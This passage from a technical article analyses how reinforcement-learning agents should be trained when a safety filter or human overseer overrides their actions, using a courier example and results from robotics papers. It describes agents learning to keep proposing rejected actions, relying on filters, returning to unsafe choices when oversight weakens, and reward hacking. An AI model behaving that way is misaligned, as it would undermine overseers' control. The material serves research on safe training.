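Subtracting $b$ from every reward therefore adds $pqb$ to the estimate, and the total bias becomes

$$-\,pq\,(4-b).$$

| Baseline | Bias | Estimated gradient (true value 0.75) |
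|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 4, the reward of the replacement action | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5.5, the average reward | +0.375 | 1.125 |
| 10, the highest reward | +1.5 | 2.25 |

Where zero falls on the reward scale does not affect which road is better, but here it changes the direction of learning. Scoring the roads 10 and 4 gives the first row, while scoring the same roads 0 and −6, as penalties, gives the last.

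The average-reward baseline seems to rescue the method, since the estimate has the right sign. But it only works because there are two roads. Bring back the back street, worth 8, and give the policy a separate preference for each road. Suppose the courier proposes the fast road and the back street equally often and almost never the slow road. The average reward is then 7.5. With executed-action credit, the push on each preference is the frequency of driving the road times its reward above the average:

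- Fast road: $0.25\times(10-7.5)=+0.625$
- Back street: $0.5\times(8-7.5)=+0.25$
- Slow road: $0.25\times(4-7.5)=-0.875$

The correct pushes are −0.25 for the fast road and +0.25 for the back street. The bad results of proposing the fast road count against the back street, which the courier rarely proposes. If training continues and the average is kept up to date, the courier ends up proposing the fast road nearly always and earning 7 instead of 8. With this baseline, the policy gradient makes the same mistake as the value table.

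A very low baseline also makes every logged action appear better than expected, so the update makes all of them more probable, much as if the agent were imitating the log. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds a similar effect in an algorithm that learns from another policy's data with truncated weights, where a negative baseline tends to keep the learner close to the policy that produced the data. Imitation is a sensible aim if the overseer is an expert at the task, but a poor one if the overseer can only brake.

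### Importance weights

The usual correction for data from another policy is to multiply each run by an *importance weight*, the probability the learner's policy gave the action divided by the probability with which it was executed. The courier proposes the fast road with probability 0.5 and drives it with probability 0.25, so those runs get a weight of 2. It proposes the slow road with probability 0.5 and drives it with probability 0.75, a weight of two thirds. The estimated gradient is

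$$0.25\times 2\times 10\times 0.5\;-\;0.75\times\tfrac23\times 4\times 0.5=2.5-1=1.5.$$

The importance-weighted gradient is 1.5, which equals $p(1-p)(10-4)$, the gradient in a world where every proposal takes effect. It differs from both the biased −0.25 and the true 0.75 because importance weights statistically undo the override, giving more weight to the runs that the overseer made rarer. This is the right gradient if the overseer will leave after training. If the overseer will stay, the weights train the courier for the wrong conditions, and with three roads they lead the courier back to the fast road and an average of 7.

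The weights also become unreliable over long tasks, because the weight of a whole run is the product of its weights at each step. If the courier passes ten such junctions, the product still averages 1, but its variance is $(4/3)^{10}-1$, or about 17. With 50 junctions, the variance is about 1.8 million, and a few runs with huge weights determine the estimate. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, call this the curse of horizon and consider such weights impractical for long tasks.

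*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) points out a further problem in robotics. Its agent controls a walking robot until the robot leaves a designated safe region, and a recovery controller then takes over. That controller may be deterministic, always producing the same motor command in the same state. The agent's policy has a probability density over a continuous range of commands, but a deterministic controller puts all its probability on a single command and has no density, so the ratio between the two is undefined. Algorithms such as V-trace and Retrace, which cap large ratios, don't help because there is no ratio to cap.

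Their solution is to drop the score at every step where the recovery controller is in charge, but keep the rewards. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of states where the agent has control, and $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of run $\tau$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_t \mathbb 1[s_t\in\mathcal M]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr)\,r(\tau)\Bigr].$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the agent has control and 0 otherwise. Changing $\theta$ can't change what the controller does, so the controller's steps contribute nothing to the derivative. The rewards from those steps still matter, because the agent's earlier actions led to the takeover. The estimate is unbiased for the reward with the controller present, which is what the trainer wants if the controller stays on after training.

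Daneshmand and colleagues tested this with PPO on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. Robots trained with ordinary PPO fell between 21 and 255 times as often during training, though much of that difference must come from their having no recovery controller. A version that kept the controller but treated its actions as the agent's own is a better test of the gradient. On a four-legged robot whose controller failed in 8.7% of its interventions, that version reached the success threshold in two of ten runs, while the full method reached it in all ten. Replacing the mask with importance weights capped at 10 reduced the reward by 40% on the same robot. The variance of the weighted gradient was up to 13 orders of magnitude larger than that of the masked one.

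The proof applies only when the state alone triggers the override. In the courier's case, the proposal triggers it, so the courier can reduce overrides by proposing another road. Masking the overridden runs would discard the +0.5 they contribute to the gradient in the earlier table, leaving 0.25, a third of the true value.

Cao and colleagues offer an alternative to weights, developed for training language models on text from an older policy. They add a penalty, called KL regularization, for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In a single decision, the adjusted reward is

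$$r(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, every action has the same adjusted reward. Let the courier's reference policy choose the two roads equally often, and let $\beta=6$. Without an overseer, the best policy takes the fast road with probability 0.73, and the adjusted reward is 7.72 for both roads. If 7.72 is also the baseline, every logged run produces an update of zero, no matter who picked the road. The overseer can change how often each road appears in the log, but it can't push the courier away from that policy.

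Cao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of updates in deterministic environments, the update leaves the best policy unchanged only if it uses weights for whole runs or this combination of penalty and baseline. When the log holds executed actions, both methods train the agent for a world without an overseer. The penalty avoids the enormous weights but changes the objective to one that keeps the agent near its reference policy.

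### Actions the overseer never allows

All these methods need *coverage*, which means that the log contains the actions the agent might choose. For a policy gradient trained behind a shield that rejects actions, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) states that any action the policy might propose must also have some chance of being executed. A shield that works as intended breaks this condition because it prevents unsafe actions from ever being executed.

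Suppose the overseer always replaces the fast road with the slow road. The courier never drives the fast road, so its entry in the value table never changes. If the entry started at 0, the courier will settle on the back street and earn 8. If it started at 12, perhaps because the programmer wanted to encourage exploration, the courier will keep proposing the fast road, and each time it will drive the slow road and earn 4.

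Importance weighting fails too. With two roads and $p=0.5$, the weight for the fast road would be 0.5 divided by 0. No run in the log takes the fast road, so the software never performs this division and reports no error. It adds up the runs on the slow road and returns a gradient of −1, whereas the gradient without an overseer would be +1.5. Allowing the fast road on rare occasions helps only a little. If the overseer lets through one fast proposal in 100, each of those runs gets a weight of 100.

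A neural network extrapolates a value for an action missing from the data instead of leaving it at its starting value. For the car whose filter limits the wheels to 20 degrees, if sharper turns earned more reward up to that limit, the critic may well predict even more at 30 degrees. The policy then moves toward 30, but the filter turns the wheels by 20 and the buffer records another good result at 20, so no run ever tests the prediction for 30. Recovery RL's robot had a related problem when its data contained only executed actions.

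Missing data can also weaken the overseer. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) examines a critic that will be part of a robot's safety filter. Standard training fills the critic's buffer with actions from a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag the robot is supposed to move. The critic learns how well that policy avoids failure, but its data rarely includes the outcome of dragging the bag across the table, the sort of action the finished filter will have to evaluate.

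Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets usually address this with *pessimism*, which means assigning low values to actions with little data. Cao and colleagues show that shifting the baseline by a constant can have this effect. Pessimism would correct the entry of 12, and the courier would take the back street. But the trainer still wouldn't know whether the fast road was dangerous or the overseer was too strict, because a log without the fast road is consistent with both.

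### Clipped actions

Motor limits give a simple example of what a correct method needs. Suppose a policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the motor accepts only values from −1 to 1. If the policy proposes 1.5, the motor receives 1. The score with respect to the mean is the command minus the mean, so it is 1.5 for the proposed command and 1 for the executed one.

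Computing the update from the proposed 1.5 is unbiased but noisy, because a proposal of 2.3 would have moved the motor the same way and earned the same reward but produced a larger update. Using the executed 1 instead makes the update biased. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a paper on teaching a legged robot to ride a skateboard, identifies this bias in updates that use the normal distribution's log-probability at the clipped command.

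Fujita and Maeda, in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, credit the executed command without bias. They replace the density at the limit with the total probability of all proposals that end up there. If $\Pi_\theta(\beta\mid s)$ is the probability of proposing a value below the upper limit $\beta$, the score for any proposal above the limit becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\log\bigl(1-\Pi_\theta(\beta\mid s)\bigr).$$

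In the example, this is about 1.53 for every proposal above 1, the average of their individual scores. The expected gradient stays the same, and the meaningless differences between those proposals disappear. The new estimator is the ordinary policy gradient of a different policy, the distribution of commands that reach the motor.

Both estimators that Fujita and Maeda compare are unbiased, so their experiments measure only the benefit of less noise. They trained PPO on ten simulated control tasks, 50 times each, and the less noisy estimator gave a higher average return over the course of training on nine of them. In longer runs with a simulated humanoid, it raised the average return from 3,107 to 3,650. In a simpler problem, its advantage almost disappeared with batches of 100 actions, as one would expect if noise was the only difference.

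*Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) argues that the conventional estimator is biased, because the value of an action at the limit differs from the value of a proposal beyond it. But if the environment does the clipping, a proposal of 1.5 has the same value as 1, and the difference is zero. The derivation yields a bias only if 1.5 is given a different value, the one it would have if the motor could carry it out. The disagreement is therefore about which environment the gradient should describe, as in the courier example, where the gradient was 0.75 or 1.5 depending on that choice.

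Another solution is to stop the policy from proposing values outside the limits. *SOMA* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to move stacks of objects, draws commands from a beta distribution over a bounded interval. The paper's stated reason is that clipping concentrates probability at the limits and weakens the gradient there. The gradient can weaken even with an unbiased estimator, because once nearly all proposals lie beyond the limit, small changes to the policy have almost no effect on the motor. However, Fujita and Maeda note that a beta policy has to become almost deterministic to choose values near the limit, while a clipped normal policy can easily choose the exact limit most of the time.

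*Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the estimator to other fixed transformations of the action, such as reducing a vector to its direction. The estimator has not become standard practice, and *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the clipping correction as one of the less frequently used additions to PPO.

The same idea repairs the courier's gradient. The courier drives the fast road with probability $p(1-q)=0.25$ and the slow road with probability $1-p(1-q)=0.75$. The derivatives of the logarithms of these two probabilities are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac16$. Crediting the executed road with these scores gives

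$$0.25\times 10\times\tfrac12\;-\;0.75\times 4\times\tfrac16=1.25-0.5=0.75,$$

the true gradient under oversight, from a log that contains no proposals. The earlier estimate of −0.25 went wrong because it paired the executed road with the probability of proposing it. The correct pairing requires $q$, the chance that the overseer replaces the fast road. An engineer can read a motor's limits from its data sheet, but a human overseer's $q$ has to be estimated.

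## Learning through a known filter

Suppose the log holds both actions and the trainer also knows the overseer's rule. Let $F(b\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the overseer executes $b$ when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. The value of a proposal then follows from the values of the executed actions:

$$Q_{\text{prop}}(s,a)=\sum_b F(b\mid s,a)\,Q_{\text{exec}}(s,b).$$

The courier can use every run, overridden or not, to learn that the roads earn 10, 4 and 8, and then calculate that proposing the fast road is worth 7. If the overseer starts intervening only one time in five, the formula gives 8.8, and the courier returns to the fast road without testing it again. In longer tasks this calculation is less direct, because $Q_{\text{exec}}$ includes the effect of later overrides and the trainer has to re-estimate it when the overseer changes.

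Most safety filters are deterministic, and for these the sum reduces to $Q_{\text{exec}}(s,\varphi(s,a))$, where $\varphi(s,a)$ is again the filter's output. A projection filter also passes safe actions unchanged, so an agent that proposed a 30-degree turn and got 20 degrees can propose 20 next time and get it. Crediting the executed action therefore often does less harm behind a projection filter than in the courier's case, where driving the fast road once does not guarantee being allowed to drive it again.

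### Two places for the filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a policy whose actions pass through a projection filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the critic estimates the value of that proposed action, and the algorithm never uses the filter's rule.

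The second approach makes the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic values executed actions, and training passes gradients back through the projection as through any other layer. The trainer therefore needs the filter's rule in a form that software can differentiate. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe actions form a convex set, one without dents or holes, so that every proposal has a single nearest safe action.

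Their first theorem is that the optimal values are the same in both designs. A given policy network behaves the same way whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment, so it earns the same reward. Conversely, the agent in the first design can get any safe action by proposing it, the same argument that Oh and colleagues used for perfect filters. Training may still not find the optimum.

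### Action aliasing

Suppose actions between 0 and 1 are safe and an executed action $\tilde a$ earns a reward of $1-(\tilde a-0.7)^2$. The best action, 0.7, is safe. The policy is deterministic and currently proposes 1.2, so the filter executes 1 and the reward is 0.91. A proposal of 5 would also be replaced by 1 and earn 0.91. Gadipudi and colleagues blamed this effect, called action aliasing, for some of their robots' collisions.

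Aliasing is a problem for a deterministic policy because such a policy learns from the critic's slope at the action it proposes. In the first design, the true value is 0.91 for every proposal above 1, so the critic's slope there is zero and the policy stays at 1.2.

In the second design, the critic for executed actions has a useful slope. At $\tilde a=1$ it is $-2(1-0.7)=-0.6$, which means that a smaller action would be better. The chain rule then multiplies this slope by the derivative of the filter:

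$$\frac{dQ_{\text{exec}}}{d\tilde a}\cdot\frac{d\varphi}{da}=-0.6\times 0=0.$$

The filter's derivative is zero because lowering the proposal from 1.2 to 1.19 still leaves the executed action at 1. Both designs compute the gradient correctly, since small changes to the proposal don't affect the reward, but a zero gradient leaves the policy stuck.

When an action has several components, aliasing removes only part of the gradient. If a car's filter limits steering to 20 degrees and leaves the throttle alone, a policy that proposes 30 degrees can still learn about the throttle. In general, the gradient loses its component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. At a corner, where two limits meet, it loses more. Markgraf and colleagues ran 50 policy updates for a single state of a navigation task, and the policy with the built-in filter got stuck at such a corner.

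Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, had already derived the general correction for deterministic policies. Where the filter intervenes, the policy's gradient has to pass through a matrix $M$ that removes the blocked directions:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;M(s)\;\nabla_{\tilde a}A(s,\tilde a)\bigr].$$

Here $A$ is the *advantage*, the value of the executed action minus the average value of the state. In the one-dimensional example, $M$ is 1 inside the safe set and 0 outside it.

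Gros and colleagues warn that leaving $M$ out generally biases the gradient. In the example the bias helps, because a gradient of −0.6 would move the proposal back toward the safe set. But if the reward peaked at 1.5 instead of 0.7, the slope at 1 would be +1, and the biased update would keep raising the proposal without changing the executed action. Because one network produces the actions in every state, these updates could also worsen its behaviour in other states.

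### A separate role for each action

A stochastic policy is less likely to get stuck. If it draws proposals from a range around 1.2, some will land at 0.8 and earn 0.99, and the policy can shift toward them. It may still get stuck if its proposals are so far outside the safe set that none land inside.

Building the filter into a stochastic policy creates a different difficulty. All the proposals above 1 pile up on the single action 1, so the filtered policy has no ordinary probability density at that point and its score is hard to define. Gros and colleagues prove that the trainer can avoid the problem by using a different action in each part of the formula:

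$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\bigl[A(s,\tilde a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr],\qquad \tilde a=\varphi(s,a).$$

The policy gradient uses the advantage of the executed action and the log-probability of the proposed one. The proof replaces the filter's projection with a slightly smoothed version that never sends two nearby proposals to the same action. The density of an executed action is then the density of its proposal times a factor for how much the smoothed filter stretches or squeezes the actions around it. This factor does not depend on $\theta$, so it disappears from the derivative of the log-density and leaves the proposal's score. Letting the smoothing shrink to zero gives the result for the real filter.

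For the courier with two roads, the formula is equivalent to crediting the proposal. In the previous section, doing so gave the true gradient of 0.75, even though the coin is not a projection.

Some algorithms don't even need to know which action the filter executed. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a critic that values states rather than actions, and in its simplest form it estimates the advantage as

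$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

No action appears in this expression. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for such algorithms, the two designs make identical updates if they start from the same parameters. In their tests, the unmodified versions of A2C had the same return and the same number of filter corrections on all four tasks, to the last reported digit. Both versions did poorly on the pendulum task, ending with about 170 corrections per run and a return of −177, while a deterministic method behind the same filter got a return of about −11.

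The proof does not cover PPO, but the argument probably carries over because PPO also uses a state-value critic. The filter in *FAITH* is a neural network that would be easy to differentiate, but its PPO updates do not pass gradients through it. When a simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk while staying out of protected areas, 99.95% of runs were safe and the robot kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. At least on that task, the policy learned to work with a complicated filter without using its derivative.

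### Where the two designs differ

For deterministic policies, the design choice does affect training. Markgraf and colleagues tested this with TD3 (twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which updates the policy by following the slope of a critic over actions. The tasks were to balance a pendulum, stabilise a quadrotor, steer past obstacles to a goal, and run a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times per task. The improved versions add a penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions, which restores a slope outside the safe set.

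The table gives average returns, where closer to zero is better. For the improved versions, it gives the return from the best setting on each task. The last column compares the computing time of the improved filter-in-policy version with that of plain TD3 when the filter is in the environment.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Filter in environment, improved | Filter in policy, improved | Relative computing time |
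|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 | 5.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 | 9.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | 3.6 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 | 12.5 |

Without improvements, passing gradients through the filter was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several of those runs never converged. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the critic. The filter's derivative is exactly zero in the blocked direction, but a learned critic is only roughly flat outside the safe set. A network fitted to values of 0.99 at 0.8, 0.91 at 1 and 0.91 at 1.2 will tend to smooth the corner at 1, leaving a slope outside the safe set that may lead the policy back inside.

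With the improvements, the filter-in-policy design matched or beat the environment design on every task in the paper's statistical tests. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it was tried with two kinds of added penalty and the environment design with only one, each at four strengths. Returns also varied a lot, with standard deviations close to 20 points for both improved versions on the navigation task.

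The extra computing time comes from solving and differentiating an optimisation problem during training. It was smallest on the navigation task, where the filter only has to check whether an action lies in a given set. On the other three tasks, the filter must also check that every state the system could reach next is safe. Given these drawbacks, leaving the filter in the environment seems a sensible default unless the trainer has time to tune the alternative.

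### Critics with filtered targets

An off-policy critic that learns the value of executed actions must also apply the filter when computing its learning target. The target includes the value of an action in the next state, where the current policy may propose an action that the filter would change. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* shows how to do this with SAC. Its filter predicts the next state using a Koopman model, which is a linear model fitted in an enlarged set of coordinates, and makes the smallest correction to the proposed action that keeps the prediction within the safety limits.

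The method stores both actions and trains the critic on the executed one, and its learning target filters the next proposal $a'$:

$$y=r+\gamma\bigl[\,Q(s',\varphi(s',a'))-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\,\bigr].$$

The last term is SAC's reward for exploration, weighted by $\alpha$. The method trains two critics and uses the lower of their values in the target.

Suppose executed actions between 0 and 1 are worth ten times their size. A critic trained only on those actions might extrapolate and value a proposal of 5 at 50, but the filter would execute 1, which is worth 10. Without filtering, the target would be 36 too high with $\gamma=0.9$, and later updates would carry this error back to earlier states.

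The policy update evaluates the critic at the unfiltered proposal, where the critic may have no data and so have to extrapolate. Filtering the proposal first would avoid this, but the gradient would then have to pass through the filter and would lose the blocked directions. The method therefore uses the unfiltered proposal and adds a penalty that keeps proposals near the actions the filter allows.

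On a task where a cart balances a pole and follows a moving target, the trained policy never broke the position limit in three training runs, while ordinary SAC broke it on 35% of steps. Their returns were 97.0 and 95.6, respectively. By the end of training, the filter corrected only about 0.02% of actions. On a simulated running robot, however, the policy broke the speed limit on 83% of steps even with the filter, and the return fell from 7,741 to 2,290. The linear model could not predict the sudden changes in speed when the feet hit the ground. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the filtered target, since no version changes only the action that the critic learns from.

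Plain Q-learning needs the filter inside its maximisation as well. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 6 to action 0.2, 3 to action 1, and 9 to action 2, which the filter has never allowed. An agent that picks the highest value proposes 2, the filter replaces it with 1, and the agent earns 3 when it could have earned 6. Gros and colleagues recommend maximising over only the safe actions, both when the agent acts and when it computes its learning target. The agent then never proposes an action that the filter would change.

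The trainer can also avoid choosing a next action. Gadipudi and colleagues used implicit Q-learning partly because their filter solves one joint problem for all the robots, and a filtered target would require solving it for every next state in a batch. Implicit Q-learning uses a state value $V(s')$ instead, and no gradient passes through the filter. It fits $V$ to the values of the executed actions in the log, with an error measure that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so $V$ is close to the value of the better actions.

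The benefit showed when they ran policies trained with three robots on 16 robots without the filter. All these policies had also learned to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states. Robots collided in 7% of episodes with implicit Q-learning and 13% with SAC. A policy that only imitated the filter, with no reward signal, collided in 2% of episodes but got fewer robots to their goals, 92.6% compared with 99.6% for both of the others. Most of the safety therefore came from querying the filter for actions in states that training had never reached, which is possible only if the trainer can query it at will.

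### A person in place of the filter

A human overseer has no formula that software can differentiate, so the overseer cannot be made a layer of the policy. Filtered targets are also impractical. The log records how the person responded to the agent's proposal at the time, but computing the target requires knowing how they would respond to a new proposal from the current policy, and training may require millions of these responses.

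Implicit Q-learning needs only the executed actions, so it can learn from a log of human overrides. But it would value the fast road at 10, as the courier's executed-action table does. It suits an agent that will later work alone, or one whose overseer reliably allows actions they have allowed before.

The gradient that pairs the reward with the proposal's log-probability transfers best. With a state-value critic, it requires the proposal, the reward and the states before and after the step, but no knowledge of the overseer's rule. It can also work when the overseer is a person who reacts to earlier events in the run, if the trainer uses each run's total reward instead of a critic. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* notes that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, does not rely on the Markov property. However, the data must come from the current policy, so a person has to keep supervising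 new runs throughout training.

One condition remains. Gros and colleagues extend their result to filters that plan several steps ahead, provided that the planning objective does not depend on the policy's parameters. A person who studies the agent and adjusts to its habits breaks the equivalent condition. Suppose the courier with two roads proposes the fast road with probability $p$, and the overseer becomes stricter the more often this happens, so that $q=p$. The average reward is

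$$J=4+6p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=0.5$, where the courier earns 5.5. The gradient estimate treats the overseer as fixed and comes out as $6p(1-p)^2$, which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes the courier toward always proposing the fast road. By then the overseer always refuses, and the courier earns 4.

A trainer might instead estimate the person's rule from the log and use the estimate as a known filter. For the courier with three roads, this means estimating $q$, and any error in $q$ causes an error six times as large in the value of proposing the fast road. After ten proposals, the standard error of that value is about 0.95, nearly as large as the one-point gap between the fast road at 7 and the back street at 8. After 100 proposals, it is 0.3. A person supervising a car rarely meets the same situation twice, so a model of their rule has to generalise from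 similar ones. A policy trained through the model may then favour proposals that the model wrongly predicts the person will accept.

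## Penalizing the agent for being overridden

A trainer who cannot model the overseer's rule can usually still see when an override happens, and the most common remedy needs little more than that. The log credits the proposed action, and the trainer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the overseer has replaced it:

$$r^*=r-c\qquad\text{or}\qquad r^*=r-w\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2 .$$

The fixed penalty $c$ is the same for every override. The distance penalty grows with the gap between the proposal $a$ and the executed action $\tilde a$, and the trainer chooses its weight $w$. The distance penalty works for steering angles but not for a choice between roads, where there is no natural way to measure how far apart two choices are. Some methods replace the reward with the penalty instead of subtracting it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that gives a negative reward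 when a human takeover begins.

### What the penalty adds

Proposing the road to the collapsed bridge earned the courier 8, the same as proposing the back street. Any penalty $c > 0$ breaks this tie, because the overseer overrides every proposal of the bridge road, so proposing it is now worth $8-c$. If the overseer later leaves, the courier keeps to the back street.

A distance penalty also makes rejected proposals differ in value. In the earlier example of action aliasing, every proposal above 1 was worth 0.91 and the policy was stuck at 1.2. With $w=1$, proposing 1.2 is worth 0.87 and proposing 1.1 is worth 0.90, so the critic has a slope that moves the policy toward 1. The penalty's slope fades to zero at the boundary, but a learned critic smooths the corner there and will probably move the policy into the safe range.

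A fixed penalty helps a deterministic policy less. It lowers the value of 1.2 and 1.1 by the same amount, so the true value is still flat above 1, with a sudden drop at the boundary. A stochastic policy can learn from the drop if some of its proposals land below 1. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with fixed penalties or none. However, the weight of a proportional penalty depends on the units, since the square of a 10-degree correction is 100 in degrees and about 0.03 in radians.

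*Safety Filtering While Training* argues that if the filter passes every safe action unchanged, the penalty in principle doesn't reduce the return the agent can achieve, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself. In practice, the paper adds, the penalty's weight affects what the agent learns. One reason is that most policies explore at random. If the best speed is exactly at the limit, a policy centred on the limit is penalized for half its proposals, so it will settle somewhat below the limit.

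### What the penalty costs the courier

The coin-flipping overseer does not pass safe actions reliably, so here the penalty has a price. Proposing the fast road leads to an override half the time and is worth

$$7-\frac{c}{2}.$$

With the back street closed, the alternative is the slow road, which has a reward of 4, and the robot switches to it only when $c$ exceeds 6. It then earns 4 per run when it could have earned 7. That loss may be acceptable if the fast road is dangerous, but the trainer has to decide that before choosing $c$.

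The penalty needed also depends on how often the overseer intervenes. With probability $q$ of an override, the courier gives up the fast road when

$$c>\frac{6(1-q)}{q}.$$

If the overseer intervenes nine times in ten, a penalty of 0.67 is enough, but if the overseer intervenes one time in five, the penalty must be 24, more than twice the largest reward in the task. Small penalties therefore work well with automatic filters that always reject the same proposals, and less well with people who catch only some of them.

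When the back street is open, the robot already prefers it to the fast road, 8 to 7. The penalty widens the gap to $1+c/2$ without changing the robot's choice. The overseer never intervenes on the back street, so the penalty there is zero whether the street is safe or just unwatched. The penalty also makes the preference harder to reverse. If the overseer starts intervening only one time in five, the fast road is worth 8.8 without a penalty, but any $c$ above 4 keeps the robot on the back street.

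### Four ways to record an override

Krasowski and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of what to write in the log. They tested four formats:

- the proposed action with the reward that followed;
- the proposed action with a fixed penalty subtracted after an override;
- the executed action with its reward;
- both, so that an overridden step produces one penalized entry for the proposal and one ordinary entry for the executed action.

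The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Five algorithm variants (TD3, SAC, deep Q-learning, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions) each had ten training runs. One filter used random replacement and the other used projection.

On the quadrotor, the penalized format gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides with either filter, averaged over the five variants. Its reward was also higher than the average for agents trained without a filter. Recording the executed action, alone or alongside the proposed one, helped during training under projection but hurt under replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. They add that the effect is prominent in PPO, the only on-policy algorithm they tested.

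The returns of the finished quadrotor policies show how much depends on the algorithm. Values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm and filter | Proposed | Proposed, with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (continuous), replacement | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| PPO (discrete), replacement | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| TD3, replacement | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
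| Deep Q-learning, replacement | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| PPO (continuous), projection | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| PPO (discrete), projection | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Deep Q-learning, projection | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

Executed-action records made PPO worse with both filters. Under projection, they helped only the off-policy algorithms, and only slightly. SAC's return under projection was −0.19 or −0.20 in every record format. On the pendulum with continuous actions, the pattern reversed for PPO, and executed-action records hurt it badly under projection (−1.14, against −0.06 for proposals) but little under replacement. Whether the algorithm is on-policy therefore seems to matter more than how the filter changes the action.

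The override rates fit the earlier analysis of the policy gradient. After training on executed actions with the replacement filter, continuous PPO still needed correction on 86% of quadrotor steps, compared with 23% when it learned from proposals and 10% with the penalty. PPO subtracts an estimate of the average reward, and the courier that did the same while learning from executed actions also kept proposing the road its overseer rejected.

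The penalty probably looks better on these two small control tasks than it would on others. Both tasks reward the agent for holding a balanced position, which is also a safe one, so the penalty and the task reward encourage the same behavior. The differences for TD3 and deep Q-learning are a few hundredths and may be noise. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests of TD3 with the filter in the environment, a distance penalty raised the return on two of four tasks and lowered it on the other two. Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties may need careful tuning elsewhere. Penalties may also fail altogether through reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward, or through goal misgeneralization, in which it learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

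### Choosing the weight

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, a simulated quadrotor has to follow a figure of eight, but the position limits are 5% tighter than the figure, so perfect tracking would break them. The training method combines a filter, a penalty on the squared correction, and starting positions that the filter has certified as safe. The comparison agents also trained with PPO, but without the filter, and some were penalized for breaking a limit. The highest possible return is 250.

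| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness of commands | Training steps that broke a limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0 |
| Filter, $w=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23 |
| Filter, $w=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22 |
| Filter, $w=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22 |
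| Filter, $w=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22 |

With the filter on, the penalty weight hardly affects the return. Changing it a thousandfold moves the return by 12 points, less than the standard deviation of about 14. The agent trained with the best weight scores only 4 points higher than the best agent trained without a filter. The clearer gains are in safety during training and in smoother flight, since an agent that keeps proposing actions the filter must override produces jerky commands.

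The penalty weight matters far more once the filter is removed. Agents with light penalties lost almost all their return, while those with weights of 10 and 100 kept nearly all of it on average. A heavy penalty thus reduces the kind of dependence on the filter that Gadipudi and colleagues measured in their three robots. Every group still broke the limits without the filter, though less often at higher weights. At $w=10$, the return without the filter had a standard deviation of 50, so some runs did much worse than the average.

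The hardware results are similar. Over five flights of a real Crazyflie drone, the average return was 316.1 for $w=1$ and 305.5 for $w=10$, out of a maximum of 375. Agents trained without the filter averaged 263.5 with no penalty and 311.7 with a violation penalty of 1. The controllers had trained in a simulator with added noise, where 47.7% of steps broke a limit with neither filter nor penalty, compared with 6.3% at $w=1$ and 2.7% at $w=10$.

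These comparisons change several things at once. In separate simulations of each combination, the penalty smoothed the commands and raised the return, while the filter accounted for most of the reduction in broken limits. The combined method took about five times as long per training step in the first simulator, but only about 13% longer in the more detailed simulator used for the hardware controllers.

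### Ending the episode at each override

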